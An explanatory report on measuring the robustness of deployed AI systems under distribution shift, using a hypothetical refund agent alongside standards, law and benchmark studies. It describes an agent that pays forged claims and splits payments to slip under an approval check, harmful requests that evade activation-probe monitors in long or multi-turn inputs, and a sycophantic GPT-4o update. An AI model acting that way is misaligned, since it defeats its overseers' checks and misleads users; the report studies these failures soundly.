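# Robustness of deployed AI systems under distribution shift, and how it is measured

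## What robustness means and what can change after release

Robustness is the degree to which an AI system keeps behaving acceptably when conditions differ from those in which its developers built and tested it. Conditions always differ somewhat. During training, developers adjust the numbers inside a model (its weights) until its outputs fit a set of examples or earn a high score. During testing, they measure how well the system does on cases held back from training. After deployment, or release, real users send the system requests that were in neither the training examples nor the test cases.

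Suppose an online retailer runs 1,000 copies of one AI agent to handle refunds. The agent is a language model that can use tools. It reads a customer's message, looks up the order, checks the refund policy, and then pays, refuses or hands the case to a member of staff. The retailer tested the agent on 5,000 past requests and liked the results. But those requests came from last year's customers under last year's policy, and engineers have since edited the agent's instructions twice. How far the test results still hold depends on what has changed and which mistakes the retailer cares about.

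### What can change

A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions under which a system was trained or tested and those under which people use it. In the simplest case, P(x, y) differs between the test and use, where P(x, y) is the probability of meeting an input x (the customer's message plus the order record) together with the correct outcome y (pay or refuse). *Algorithmic Robustness* (Jensen, LaMacchia and colleagues, 2023) notes that machine-learning researchers also call such changes "concept shift" and "dataset shift".

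The joint distribution P(x, y) can be written as P(x) · P(y | x) or as P(y) · P(x | y), and in each case either factor can change while the other stays the same.

An input shift occurs when P(x) changes but P(y | x) does not. For example, the retailer opens in Austria and customers start writing in Austrian German. The same claims are still valid, but the agent now misreads some of them. An input shift can matter even when no new kind of input appears. ISO (2025), the international standards body, gives the example of a speech recogniser designed for equal numbers of men and women but used where 80% of speakers are men. If the recogniser were right on 88% of men's utterances and 96% of women's (invented figures), its overall accuracy would fall from 92% in testing to 89.6% in use.

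The frequency of outcomes shifts when P(y) changes but P(x | y) stays the same. Suppose the agent wrongly refuses 10% of valid claims and wrongly pays 2% of invalid ones. If 20% of claims are invalid, it makes 80 wrong refusals and 4 wrong payments per 1,000 requests. If word spreads that the retailer pays easily and the invalid share rises to 60%, the same agent makes 40 wrong refusals and 12 wrong payments. Its accuracy rises from 91.6% to 94.8%, even though wrong payments triple.

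The relation between input and outcome, P(y | x), can change after release. If the retailer cuts its refund window from 30 days to 14, a request sent on day 20 looks the same as before, but the correct answer is now the opposite. More testing on old requests cannot reveal this, because their recorded answers follow the old policy. *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies* (Ullrich, Zimmer et al., 2025) argues more generally that when the underlying relation changes, a system with a fixed learned mapping is dependable only while conditions match its training. If the relation stays the same, the mapping can work beyond the training data, though the system may have learned an oversimplified version of the relation from limited data.

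P(x, y) describes one-shot decisions, but agents make a series of decisions, and their outputs can alter their later inputs. For example, a generous refund agent attracts more false claims. ISO's draft has a separate property for such systems, reachability, which is whether an agent acting step by step can arrive in a specified set of states. The Spanish AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), explains in its robustness guide that those states may be goals to attain or failures to avoid. ISO acknowledges that reachability is hard to test by sampling, because the sample will miss some sequences that lead to failure states, and the probability of those sequences is hard to estimate.

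The changes described so far are environmental shifts, which occur outside the agent, in users, inputs, tools, other actors or the physical world. An internal shift is a change in the system itself after testing, in its weights, instructions, memory, or the software and hardware that serve it. If f is the function that turns inputs into actions, a test estimates how often f goes wrong under P. Environmental shift changes P, while internal shift changes f, so the test result then applies to an earlier version of the system.

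Internal shift can happen without anyone deciding to change the system's behaviour. According to ISO's draft, moving a neural network to particular hardware can alter its numerical precision and the order of its arithmetic, so the draft recommends checking the network again against the original thresholds. For networks that keep learning in use, ISO calls for tests on both the new data and the old, since a system can improve on one and get worse on the other. Jensen and colleagues distinguish systems that ignore a change, systems that respond to it with fixed rules, and systems that adapt by learning from it. Adaptation may cover the widest range of environmental shifts, but it works by changing the system, so each adaptation is also an internal shift that somebody has to test.

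### What the standards and the law require

The international standard for AI vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989, *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), defines robustness ambitiously, as the ability of a system to "maintain its level of performance under any circumstances". Europe adopted the standard without modification in June 2023, and the 2025 draft, which takes its terms from the standard, repeats the phrase.

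No system meets this definition if it is read literally, and no finite set of tests could show that one did. Older engineering usage was more modest. A 2010 definition in *Robustness (glossary)*, from the systems engineering reference work SEBoK, describes robustness as the degree to which a system functions correctly given invalid inputs or stressful conditions. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, borrows a different ISO text that uses the phrase "a variety of circumstances". Unlike the performance definitions, it adds that a robust system should also keep potential harm to people small in unexpected settings.

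ISO's draft narrows "any circumstances" in its practical part, which requires an organisation to write down the domain in which it intends people to use the system and to state whether it is assessing unusual conditions inside that domain or conditions outside it. For a speech recogniser built for the German spoken in Germany, a bad microphone is an in-domain problem, while an Austrian speaker is an out-of-distribution one. The organisation sets a threshold before the assessment. If performance drops by less than the threshold, the system counts as robust only in the respect assessed.

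One can write this relative notion down. Let M(P) be the system's performance under conditions P, let P₀ be the test conditions, let S be the stated set of shifted conditions, and let τ be the largest acceptable drop. The system is robust with respect to S if

M(P₀) − M(P) ≤ τ for every P in S.

A stricter local version applies to a single input. In AESIA's example, a classifier correctly labels an image as a car, and the requirement might be that it also labels every copy of the image rotated by 5 degrees as a car. The guarantee does not extend to other images. A looser version, which ISO also describes, requires the estimated probability of a violation to be below a threshold fixed in advance. This version gives no guarantee, but it allows a wider search, which can still find counterexamples.

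The drop-based formula has two weaknesses. First, Jensen and colleagues point out that a shift can make the task harder, so that even an ideal system would do worse. A self-driving car takes longer to arrive in a snowstorm, and some of that delay is not caused by brittleness. They conclude that robustness is relative and a matter of degree, with one system more robust than another. Second, a system that already performs badly has little room to get worse. An agent that is right 60% of the time in testing and 59% in use passes almost any threshold on the drop. A sensible criterion therefore also sets a minimum level of performance.

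The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law that sorts AI systems by risk, sets robustness requirements for high-risk systems in Article 15. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must reach "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle (paragraph 1). They must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults or inconsistencies "within the system or the environment" in which they operate, which covers both internal and environmental shift (paragraph 4). Developers of systems that keep learning must limit feedback loops in which biased outputs become later inputs (also paragraph 4). Paragraph 5 covers deliberate attacks.

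Article 15 does not define robustness and sets no numerical threshold for it. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lost in Vagueness* that providers are left without metrics or acceptance thresholds because the Act is designed to state general duties and leave the technical detail to standards. Those standards are late. In December 2025, AESIA was still waiting for the European standard on accuracy and robustness. In July 2026, Luxembourg's standards portal listed a European quality-management standard among the major published standards, but none on robustness (Portail Qualité, *AI Act and Standardization*, 2026). The duties have also been delayed. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that an amending regulation moved the main high-risk deadline to 2 December 2027, with other high-risk duties following in August 2028. A refund agent would probably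 fall outside the high-risk categories anyway.

The law departs from the ISO vocabulary on one point of substance. Article 15 allows a provider to achieve robustness through backup or fail-safe plans, and AESIA quotes the Act's recital 75, which mentions mechanisms that allow a system "to safely interrupt its operation" when it leaves set boundaries. A refund agent that stops and calls a human whenever it meets an unfamiliar kind of claim has not maintained its performance, but it may still satisfy the law, and a retailer would often want it to hand over such claims.

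### Reliability, resilience and safety

Writers use three neighbouring words for overlapping ideas, and the standards do not keep them fully apart.

Reliability, in the ISO wording that NIST quotes, means performing as required without failure for a given period under given conditions. Robustness concerns how a system performs when conditions change, and most definitions of it don't mention a period. The refund agent could run reliably for a year on ordinary German requests and still fail badly on its first day in Austria. The distinction isn't sharp, since AESIA and ISO's draft both cite a quality standard, ISO/IEC 25059, that classes robustness as one part of reliability.

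Resilience concerns how a system copes once something has gone wrong. NIST defines it as the ability to return to normal function after an unexpected adverse event, and says a resilient system also withstands internal and external change. ISO (2024), in a draft on systems resilience, defines it as providing the required capability in the face of adversity, and notes that the capability required then can differ from what is required normally. For example, if the payment service goes down, the retailer may accept an agent that only logs requests. Article 15 uses "resilient" to set out its robustness requirements, so a lawyer and an engineer can easily misunderstand each other.

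A safe system, in the ISO wording that NIST adopts, does not, under defined conditions, lead to a state that endangers life, health, property or the environment. An agent that refuses to act on anything unusual could be quite safe but not at all robust. A robust but unsafe system is more worrying, because it can maintain its performance on the measured task through every shift in the test plan while causing harm that the metric does not cover.

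### Capabilities and goals

*2-D Robustness* (Mikulik, 2019) describes trained systems that pursue an objective acquired in training, which may differ from the objective the trainers scored. The difference does not show in familiar conditions, because training selected the system for scoring well there. In a new situation, the system's capabilities may fail, so that it achieves little, or it may remain capable but no longer pursue the intended goal, so that it competently achieves something its developers never wanted.

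Suppose the refund agent was trained with rewards for closing cases and satisfying customers. Last year, when requests were honest, paying valid claims quickly achieved both. Then suppose organised fraudsters start submitting forged receipts. One agent trained this way gets confused by the forgeries and stalls, so a queue builds up. Another recognises the forgeries but pays anyway, because paying closes the case and satisfies the claimant. If payments above €200 need approval, it splits them to avoid the check. Both agents would score lower on a single scale of robustness, but the retailer would much prefer the first.

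Mikulik concludes that greater robustness is not always an improvement. Robust capabilities are good only to the extent that the goal is equally robust, and for some systems, total confusion in a new situation would be better than skilled pursuit of the wrong objective. In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco di Langosco and Sharkey later gave what they describe as the first explicit experimental demonstrations of this failure. Their agents, which learned by trial and reward, kept their capabilities outside the training conditions but pursued the wrong objective there.

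Mikulik admits that the idea's main weakness is measurement. Ordinary robustness can be measured by the drop in performance between familiar and unfamiliar conditions, but nobody had an agreed way to measure capabilities and goals separately. A reader of the post, William_S, suggested inferring from the system's behaviour what it seems to be pursuing in the new conditions, then measuring how much training a fresh system needs to pursue that equally well. But behaviour alone doesn't show whether a failure comes from capabilities or goals, because a failed attempt at one goal can look just like a skilful pursuit of another. Experiments help to distinguish them. For example, if the refund agent refuses forged claims as soon as someone tells it to check for forgery, it already had the ability to do so.

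### What a robustness claim has to state

Stating a robustness claim in full removes much of the confusion about it. In *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (October 2026), Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues argue that an assessment must specify what is being assessed, the behaviour at issue and its acceptance criterion, and the evaluation conditions. In their example, an image classifier must keep a stated minimum accuracy when testers add Gaussian noise (random changes to the pixels that follow a bell curve) at a stated severity. A classifier that passes this test may still fail on images with fog.

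Owotogbe and colleagues screened 2,890 records, kept 74 studies, and derived 43 requirements that any method of auditing robustness should meet. They then asked 128 practitioners to rate the requirements, and 81.2% of the 5,504 ratings expressed agreement. I would give that figure limited weight, because it is easy to agree that a requirement sounds relevant and the study did not test the requirements in real audits. The practitioners also added a 44th requirement that the literature had missed, covering external components and supply chains. I find this addition more informative than the ratings, because it suggests that people who run these systems worry about parts they do not control.

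Each element of the claim does real work, as the refund agent shows.

A robustness claim first needs to specify the system it covers. "The agent" could mean the language model, the model with its instructions and tools, or all 1,000 copies plus the staff who review hard cases. Owotogbe and colleagues stress that failures can arise from interactions among components, so a test of the model alone may not support a conclusion about the whole system.

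Robustness also depends on which behaviour counts as unacceptable, which Tamponi and colleagues call the question of "robustness of what". They give two examples. For a children's video filter, letting a harmful video through is much worse than blocking a harmless one. For a shoplifting detector, operators may accept false alarms to catch more thieves. When the share of invalid claims rose to 60%, the refund agent was robust as measured by accuracy but far from robust in terms of wrongful payments.

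The shifts also need to be defined carefully. In *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024) consider it generally impractical to measure an AI system's overall robustness, but feasible to measure its resistance to specific, well-defined conditions. Fog and heavy rain matter a great deal for the driverless regional train in their case study, but generally not for vehicles that never leave a factory hall. Authors also disagree about whether robustness includes resistance to attacks. Jensen and colleagues set attacks aside as a matter of security, whereas ISO's draft counts resistance to them as part of in-domain robustness. Measured robustness can be very different when inputs are chosen to make a system fail than when they are ordinary.

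Finally, someone has to set the acceptance threshold, because no measurement supplies it. They have to decide, before seeing the results, how many wrongful payments are too many.

Owotogbe and colleagues warn that changes in the data, the model or the conditions of use can make earlier evidence unrepresentative, so even a complete claim can become outdated. The retailer has edited its agent's instructions twice since the test, so the test results may already be unrepresentative.

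### A working definition

A robustness claim can state all of this and still omit the retailer's largest risk, which is that many copies fail at once. Suppose each of the 1,000 copies has a 1-in-1,000 chance, on any given day, of starting to pay every claim it sees, at a cost of €5,000 before staff stop it. If the copies fail independently, about one fails per day and the retailer loses about €5,000 a day on average. If they share a flaw that makes them all fail together, the retailer loses €5 million on about one day in 1,000 and nothing on the others. The average failure rate and average daily loss are the same in both cases, so a test that reports only averages would give the same result for both, even though losing €5 million in one day might close the business.

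As a working definition, a system is robust if it is unlikely to enter correlated failure states that cause more than a tolerated amount of harm, under a stated set of environmental and internal shifts and over a stated time horizon.

This definition combines ideas from several literatures, and no single author proposes it. The stated set of shifts comes from the relative definitions, including that of the philosophers Freiesleben and Grote, whom Tamponi and colleagues cite for treating robustness as a relation among targets, modifiers, domains and tolerance thresholds. Article 15 and NIST both mention change inside the system as well as around it. The time horizon, the period over which one counts failures and the harm they cause, comes from the reliability literature. A failure state is a condition in which the system does or is about to do unacceptable harm, and it combines the endangering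 states of the safety definition with ISO's reachable states. Correlated failures coincide more often than they would by chance. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, are among those who observe that dependence on shared models or infrastructure can cause them.

For the refund agents, such a claim might be that, with at least 99% probability, correlated failures will cost the retailer and its customers less than €100,000 in total over 90 days. The claim allows for up to 60% of refund requests being invalid, Austrian customers joining, and the retailer making up to three changes to the agents' instructions or model. Another retailer could reasonably choose different numbers. The total includes customers' losses because a wrongly refused refund harms the customer even though it saves the retailer money.

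The definition covers only correlated failures, but isolated errors can also add up to great harm over time, so an assessor has to count them separately. It also doesn't cover shifts outside the stated set. A developer can make almost any system look robust by keeping that set small, which is a good reason to ask for the list of shifts before looking at the score.

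## Changes in the environment and how tests measure them

Customers are one source of environmental shift for the refund agents. New customers word the same request differently. One writes a full paragraph with an order number, while another types "refund pls, wrong size". Existing customers change too. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) studied WildChat, a collection of a million queries that people sent to OpenAI models between April 2023 and May 2024. In the samples they read, later messages tended to be longer and to contain explicit instructions about format, while earlier ones were more casual. Heavy users often reused the same template.

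Conversations can also grow longer than the ones in the tests. In 2023, users of Microsoft's Bing Chat found that during extended conversations it produced made-up facts, repeated them after being corrected, and sometimes generated hostile messages or declarations of affection. In response, Microsoft capped the length of conversations. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites the case as evidence that an AI system's behaviour can degrade within a single session.

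An agent's tools and data formats change too. For example, a payment service might rename a field, or an order database might start returning "Jan 15, 2025" instead of "2025-01-15". *One Task, Many Interfaces* (Tajdini, Kaur and Qi, 2026) explains why such small changes can cause failures. When an agent trains on one fixed set of tools, it makes the same calls and earns the same reward whether it reads the tool descriptions or picks tools by their familiar names. Training therefore doesn't favour reading the descriptions, and an agent that relies on names fails once somebody renames a tool.

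Physical conditions can affect systems with cameras, microphones or motors. For example, someone may nudge a camera, an obstacle may block the usual path, or a motor may respond late.

Finally, a system can change its own environment. A robot that knocks over a box then has to work around it. A research agent that slightly misreads a question runs a different web search, and its later steps build on the wrong results. The generous refund agent attracts false claims more gradually, over weeks, as customers decide to file them. A test with a fixed list of claims cannot detect this effect, because the claims stay the same however generously the agent pays. To measure it, the retailer would have to send some real customers to the agent and others to staff, then compare each group's later claims. Even then, word could spread between the groups and distort the comparison.

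### Shifts before a run and shifts during it

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (October 2026), a benchmark for AI-controlled robot arms, separates shifts by when they begin. A static shift is in place before the robot starts and follows fixed settings throughout the run. A runtime shift begins after the robot has started, at a point that depends on what has happened so far. For example, a basket may start in an unfamiliar place, or it may move while the arm is reaching for it. Static shifts test whether learned behaviour extends to new conditions, while runtime shifts test whether the robot can adjust partway through.

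The benchmark applied 22 static and 20 runtime shifts to 17 robot policies, which are trained models that turn camera images and an instruction into movements. On eight unaltered tabletop tasks, the policies' success rates ranged from 63.8% to 98.5%. Runtime shifts lowered success rates by an average of 26.5 percentage points, and static shifts lowered every policy's success rate by at least 25 points.

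Success under a change present from the start did not predict success under a similar change made during the run. The policy LingBot-VA succeeded 56.7% of the time when the target container was in a new position from the start, but only 29.2% when the container moved during the run. Camera changes showed the opposite pattern, with 6.3% success when the camera was changed from the start and 60.8% when it was changed during the run. A plausible reason is that a robot well into its task relies less on the camera, whereas moving the container means the robot's current movement is no longer correct.

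The developers also tested ways for five of the policies to recover from runtime shifts. Pausing raised success by 19 to 28 points for four of them and lowered it by 16 points for the fifth. Replaying the actions from an undisturbed run lowered average success for all five, by 17 to 41 points, presumably because those actions suited the scene before it changed. A refund agent could make a similar mistake by resending a planned payment after the customer has changed the order.

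### The performance ratio

A common way to summarise such results is to divide accuracy under shift by baseline accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues use

R = min(Acc_shift / Acc₀, 1),

where Acc₀ is the share of tasks the agent completes under ordinary conditions and Acc_shift is the share it completes under the shift. If accuracy falls from 80% to 72%, R is 72/80 = 0.9.

Failures have risen from 20 per 100 tasks to 28, a 40% increase that the ratio makes look modest. The ratio also doesn't show the starting level, since a fall from 40% to 36% gives 0.9 too. And it records only the net change. The agent might have failed on 8 tasks it used to complete, or failed on 20 and newly succeeded on 12. In the second case, its result changed on 32 tasks out of 100, and the retailer would find it much harder to predict what the agent will do.

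Like plain accuracy, the ratio counts a wrongful refusal the same as a wrongful payment, so Rabanser and colleagues score the severity of violations separately. Capping the ratio at 1 also introduces a small bias. When a shift has no real effect, chance will push some measured ratios above 1 and others below it. The cap lowers only the ratios above 1, so the average comes out slightly under 1.

### Worst-group performance

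Suppose the 72% comes from 1,000 refund requests, 900 from Germany and 100 from Austria. The agent handles 76% of the German requests correctly (684) and 36% of the Austrian ones (36), for a total of 720. Dividing these rates by the original 80% gives a ratio of 0.9 overall but 0.45 for Austria.

Worst-group performance reports the lowest accuracy among a set of groups:

Acc_worst = min over groups g of Acc_g.

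It prevents good results on a large group from masking bad results on a small one. But someone has to choose the groups first, and results for small groups are noisy. With 100 Austrian requests, the 36% has a margin of error of about nine points either way. If the retailer checks twenty groups of that size, one may well look bad by chance.

A low average error obscured a serious weakness in some safety monitors at Google DeepMind. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, studied activation probes, small classifiers that flag harmful requests by reading a language model's internal numbers as it processes them. They combined nine error rates into a weighted average, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed harmful request. A standard type of probe had an error of only 3.5% by this measure, but it missed 88%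 of the harmful requests placed inside very long inputs and 36% of those that developed over several turns of conversation.

A long input can cause a probe to miss harmful text. A probe might score each token (a word or part of a word), average the scores and raise an alarm if the average is above zero. If a harmful passage of 100 tokens scoring +10 each appears with 100 harmless tokens scoring −1 each, the average is 4.5 and the probe raises an alarm. If the same passage appears in an input of 900,000 tokens, the rest of them harmless, the average is almost exactly −1 and there is no alarm. The standard probe in the study gave some tokens more weight than others, but this evidently did not help enough.

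Kramár and colleagues therefore built probes that score short stretches of text and keep the highest score. The probe they selected missed only 3% of the harmful long inputs. Keeping the highest score gives longer texts more chances to trigger a false alarm, and one variant flagged 82% of ordinary long inputs. The selected probe flagged 1.2%, but it still missed 26% of the harmful multi-turn conversations, even though the training data had included such conversations.

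### Changing one condition at a time

Groups in real traffic differ in many ways at once, so a low score for Austrians does not show what caused it. To isolate a cause, testers use controlled perturbation. They take a task, change one condition while keeping the goal and the correct answer the same, and run the system on both versions. If the results differ by more than repeated runs normally would, the change caused the difference.

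Rabanser and colleagues did this with 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark whose questions require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. They also used τ-bench, which simulates customer service tasks such as refunds. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues kept the other 26.

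They ran each task five times under baseline conditions and then made three kinds of change:

- **Wording.** A language model rewrote each instruction in five ways, with the typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments of real users.
- **Formats.** The tools returned the same information in a different form, such as "2:00 PM" for "14:00:00", or used renamed fields.
- **Faults.** Each call to a tool had a 20% chance of triggering a timeout, server error or similar fault.

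Most models scored near the ceiling on faults and formats. Their scores differed more on wording, especially on GAIA, where several models lost a good deal of accuracy when only the phrasing changed. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that rewording does less harm on τ-bench because an agent there has few valid actions to choose from. On GAIA, a slightly different reading of the question can lead the agent to an entirely different search.

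The good results on faults need some discounting. In the published pseudocode, the test software itself retries a faulty call up to three times before the agent receives an error, and the retries succeed with probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The chance that a call finally fails is therefore

0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.021,

or about 2%. An agent that makes ten calls would meet a lasting fault in only about one task in five. The τ-bench sample is also small, and a single task accounts for 3.8 percentage points of accuracy.

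Some of the accuracy lost in the wording tests may come from rewrites that made the instructions wrong or harder to follow. The protocol discarded rewrites shorter than ten characters but describes no separate check that the others kept every detail of the task.

Rabanser and colleagues caution that they tested only a narrow range of the changes agents encounter in use. They did not test reorganised databases, new versions of a tool's interface or documents with changing layouts.

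*AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026), a newer study, found much larger losses. The researchers altered one of four sources of information at a time: the user's message, the written procedures, the context carried over from earlier work, or the descriptions of the tools. They removed something the agent needed, added something irrelevant or inserted something false, which gave 12 combinations. In one example, which could also have happened at the refund retailer, an outdated policy document leads a customer-service agent to approve a refund that the current rules forbid. A separate language model checked that each altered task contained exactly one change and still had a solution. Where information was missing, the agent could succeed by asking for it.

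Xu and colleagues ran ten frontier models on 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks, APEX-Agents (banking, consulting and law) and Toolathlon (work across many software tools). Every model did worse on the altered tasks. The average relative loss was 21.8% on APEX-Agents and 26.4% on Toolathlon, equivalent to performance ratios of 0.78 and 0.74. Five of the models scored as follows on APEX-Agents:

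| Model | Original tasks | Altered tasks | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 85.5 | 80.6 | 0.94 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 | 47.0 | 0.53 |
| Hunyuan-3-High | 64.0 | 54.1 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 64.0 | 36.4 | 0.57 |
| Kimi-K3 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 0.98 |

Hunyuan-3-High and Qwen3.8-Max were level on the original tasks but far apart on the altered ones, so a buyer who looked only at the original score would have missed the difference. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the best original score of the ten models but fell to seventh on the altered tasks. The ratio can also mislead a buyer. Kimi-K3 had the best ratio and DeepSeek-V4-Flash the worst, yet DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored higher on the altered tasks.

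The average score fell by 15.3 points on APEX-Agents and by 6.6 points on Toolathlon. The relative loss was larger on Toolathlon, however, because its original average was only 25.

One likely reason these models struggled, when those in the earlier study coped so well with faulty tools, is that a timeout produces an error message an agent can react to, while a false tool description does not. Xu and colleagues found that rewriting a tool's description did about four times as much damage as adding or removing a tool. They also read 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed an altered task after completing the original, and found that it rarely questioned the altered information.

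Success rates also don't measure how much extra computation a model needs to handle changes. When Hunyuan-3-High succeeded on altered tasks, it used 73% more tokens on average. The median barely changed, so a few very long runs account for the increase. Those runs would matter to a retailer with a fixed computing budget even if every refund were correct.

Not every model scores near-perfectly on changed formats. Tajdini and colleagues trained two small open models, with 3 and 4 billion parameters, to use tools. The accuracy of a model trained in the standard way fell by nearly 25% when the tool interface changed in ways that were absent from training.

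### Shift in real users' messages

Researchers created all of these changes. Seegmiller and Preum instead used differences that arose naturally in WildChat. They divided the messages by date, place and type of user (how early people started and how much they wrote), and formed 192 pairings of training data with later or different users.

The test for each pairing compared two versions of the same open model, one trained on messages from the original period or group and the other on data that matched the new users. Both versions then answered 100 of the new users' messages, and GPT-4o judged which answer was better.

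When the data differed by date, the mismatched model lost 44% of the comparisons and won 37%. When they differed by type of user or by place, it lost about 88% and won 1–2%. The paper's "73% average loss" is the average of these loss rates across the three kinds of shift, not a 73% fall in performance. The win and loss rates do not show how much worse the model's answers were, because a model can lose nearly every comparison by a small margin.

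The size of the shift did not predict the size of the loss very well. Seegmiller and Preum scored the similarity of the sets of messages from 0 to 1, with random samples from the whole collection scoring 0.96. Sets from different dates scored 0.54, and sets from different types of user scored 0.61. User groups were slightly more alike than periods, yet a mismatch between user groups led to twice as many losses. The design may explain part of this, because in the comparison over time the matched model trained on every month up to the test, including the months that the mismatched model had trained on, while the user groups had no such overlap.

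The study used English messages from 2023 and 2024 and models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, so its results probably do not apply to today's largest models. It is more relevant to a retailer that trains a small model on its own old customer chats, because the training data come only from the retailer's existing customers.

### Shifts that the data do not reveal

Seegmiller and Preum could train a comparison model on data from the new users. A retailer about to expand in Austria may have a sample of Austrian requests but no record yet of the correct decisions. It can still estimate its future error rate by reweighting old cases to resemble the new ones:

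L_adj = average over old cases of w(x) · ℓ, with w(x) = P_new(x) / P_old(x),

where ℓ is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. Suppose 90% of old requests were German, with a 5% error rate, and 10% were Austrian, with a 35% error rate. The overall error rate was 8%. If Austrians will make up 40% of requests, each old Austrian case gets a weight of 0.4/0.1 = 4 and each German case a weight of 0.6/0.9 = 0.67. The estimated error rate rises to 17%.

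The estimate is right only if new Austrian requests are as difficult as old ones. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, point out that this calculation misses some differences. A difference may lie outside the text, such as whether the claimant belongs to a fraud ring, or it may be in the text but missing from the numerical summary that the model uses.

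They tested a more refined version of the adjustment on GPT-4.1, using mathematics problems that were probably in its training data and altered versions that probably were not. Some alterations changed only surface details such as the numbers, while others changed the reasoning required. The adjusted estimate was too optimistic in both cases, and more so when the reasoning had changed.

Lin and colleagues then derived an upper limit on the true error:

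L_new ≤ L_adj + ρ · C_Y · C_D · σ · ν.

The retailer can calculate σ and ν from its data. σ measures how much of the variation in errors the observed features leave unexplained, and ν is the square root of the average squared weight, which grows as the old and new requests become less alike. The other three terms describe how much the hidden factors affect errors (C_Y), how much they differ between old and new conditions (C_D), and how closely those two effects coincide (ρ). In the example, σ is about 0.26 and ν about 1.41, so the error rate could be as high as 20.6% if the product of the three hidden terms is 0.1, or 35% if it is 0.5.

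The limit depends heavily on which of these values is right, and the data cannot determine that. Lin and colleagues suggest leaving out a recorded feature, measuring how much that distorts the estimate, and assuming that the hidden factors are about as strong as that feature. This is sensible, but a new fraud scheme could have a stronger effect than anything in last year's records. The method also requires that every kind of new case had some chance of appearing among the old ones. A new payment tool or refund law would break that condition.

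### Whether gains carry over

An early study for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found little sign that making a system robust to one shift also protects it against others, which suggests that a short list of tests may not be enough. For the study, researchers at Stanford evaluated more than 500 image models on recognising animal species, classifying cancer in medical images and identifying land use from satellite images. They measured accuracy on familiar images, accuracy on slightly unfamiliar images, detection of very unfamiliar images, resistance to tampering, and whether the models' confidence matched their accuracy. Almost every change to the training improved only one of these five measures.

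Pre-training was the main exception. Models first trained on a large, general dataset improved on several measures at once, though they were slightly less accurate on familiar images. Today's language models are all extensively pre-trained, but their robustness still varies between settings. Among the ten models that Xu and colleagues tested, a model's rank on one of the two benchmarks was almost unrelated to its rank on the other. More capable models tended to lose less performance, but the trend was weak and not statistically significant.

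Training on one kind of variation helps less with other kinds. Tajdini and colleagues found that agents trained on many versions of a tool interface still performed worse when they met a new kind of change. Agents did better when training also penalised them for choosing differently when two interfaces offered equivalent tools. In the *Gemini* monitors, training a standard probe directly on long inputs cut its miss rate on them to 1.3%, but it still missed 29% of harmful multi-turn conversations.

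*LIBERO-Pro2.0* tested one robot policy on new tasks under five kinds of shift, before and after extra training. The training raised average success from 47.9% to 70.1%, but most of the gain came from tests with obstacles in the robot's path, where success rose from 19.8% to 96.3%. With a changed camera, success was only 20.8% even after the extra training.

Robustness to separate shifts may not carry over to their combination either. One policy, OpenVLA-OFT, succeeded 69.6% of the time under one static shift and 94.2% under another. If the two had acted independently, it should have succeeded roughly 66% of the time under both, but it succeeded only 12.5% of the time. Four other policies scored between 9% and 13% on the same pair. Those scores are close to one in eight, and the benchmark has eight test tasks, so the pair may have made seven of them almost impossible for any policy. But other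 pairs lowered success rates without that pattern. The policy π0.5 coped well when the target container moved during a run and when it had to recover from a disruption, yet it succeeded only 22.9% of the time when both happened together. A refund agent that passes separate tests for Austrian German and for a renamed payment tool could likewise fail when the retailer introduces both at the same time.

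## Changes inside the system after release

An internal shift changes f, the function that turns a request into an action, even if customers, tools and policies all stay the same. Written out in full, the action is

a = f(x; θ, s, m, k, h),

where x is the request, θ is the weights, s is the standing instructions (the system prompt), m is whatever the agent carries over from earlier work, including the conversation so far, k is the software that runs the model, with its settings, and h is the hardware. The retailer's test on 5,000 old requests measured f at one combination of these five.

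### New weights

Developers often replace a model's weights without changing its name. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in the model's first year in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an April 2025 update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

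OpenAI trains such updates by having the model write answers, scoring them with several reward signals, and adjusting the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

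The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI had decided that the behaviour was unacceptable. That night it edited the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The faulty model was in use for roughly five days. OpenAI did not say what share of traffic was affected, but the completed rollout implies nearly all GPT-4o conversations in ChatGPT from Friday to Monday. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, though some will have used other models.

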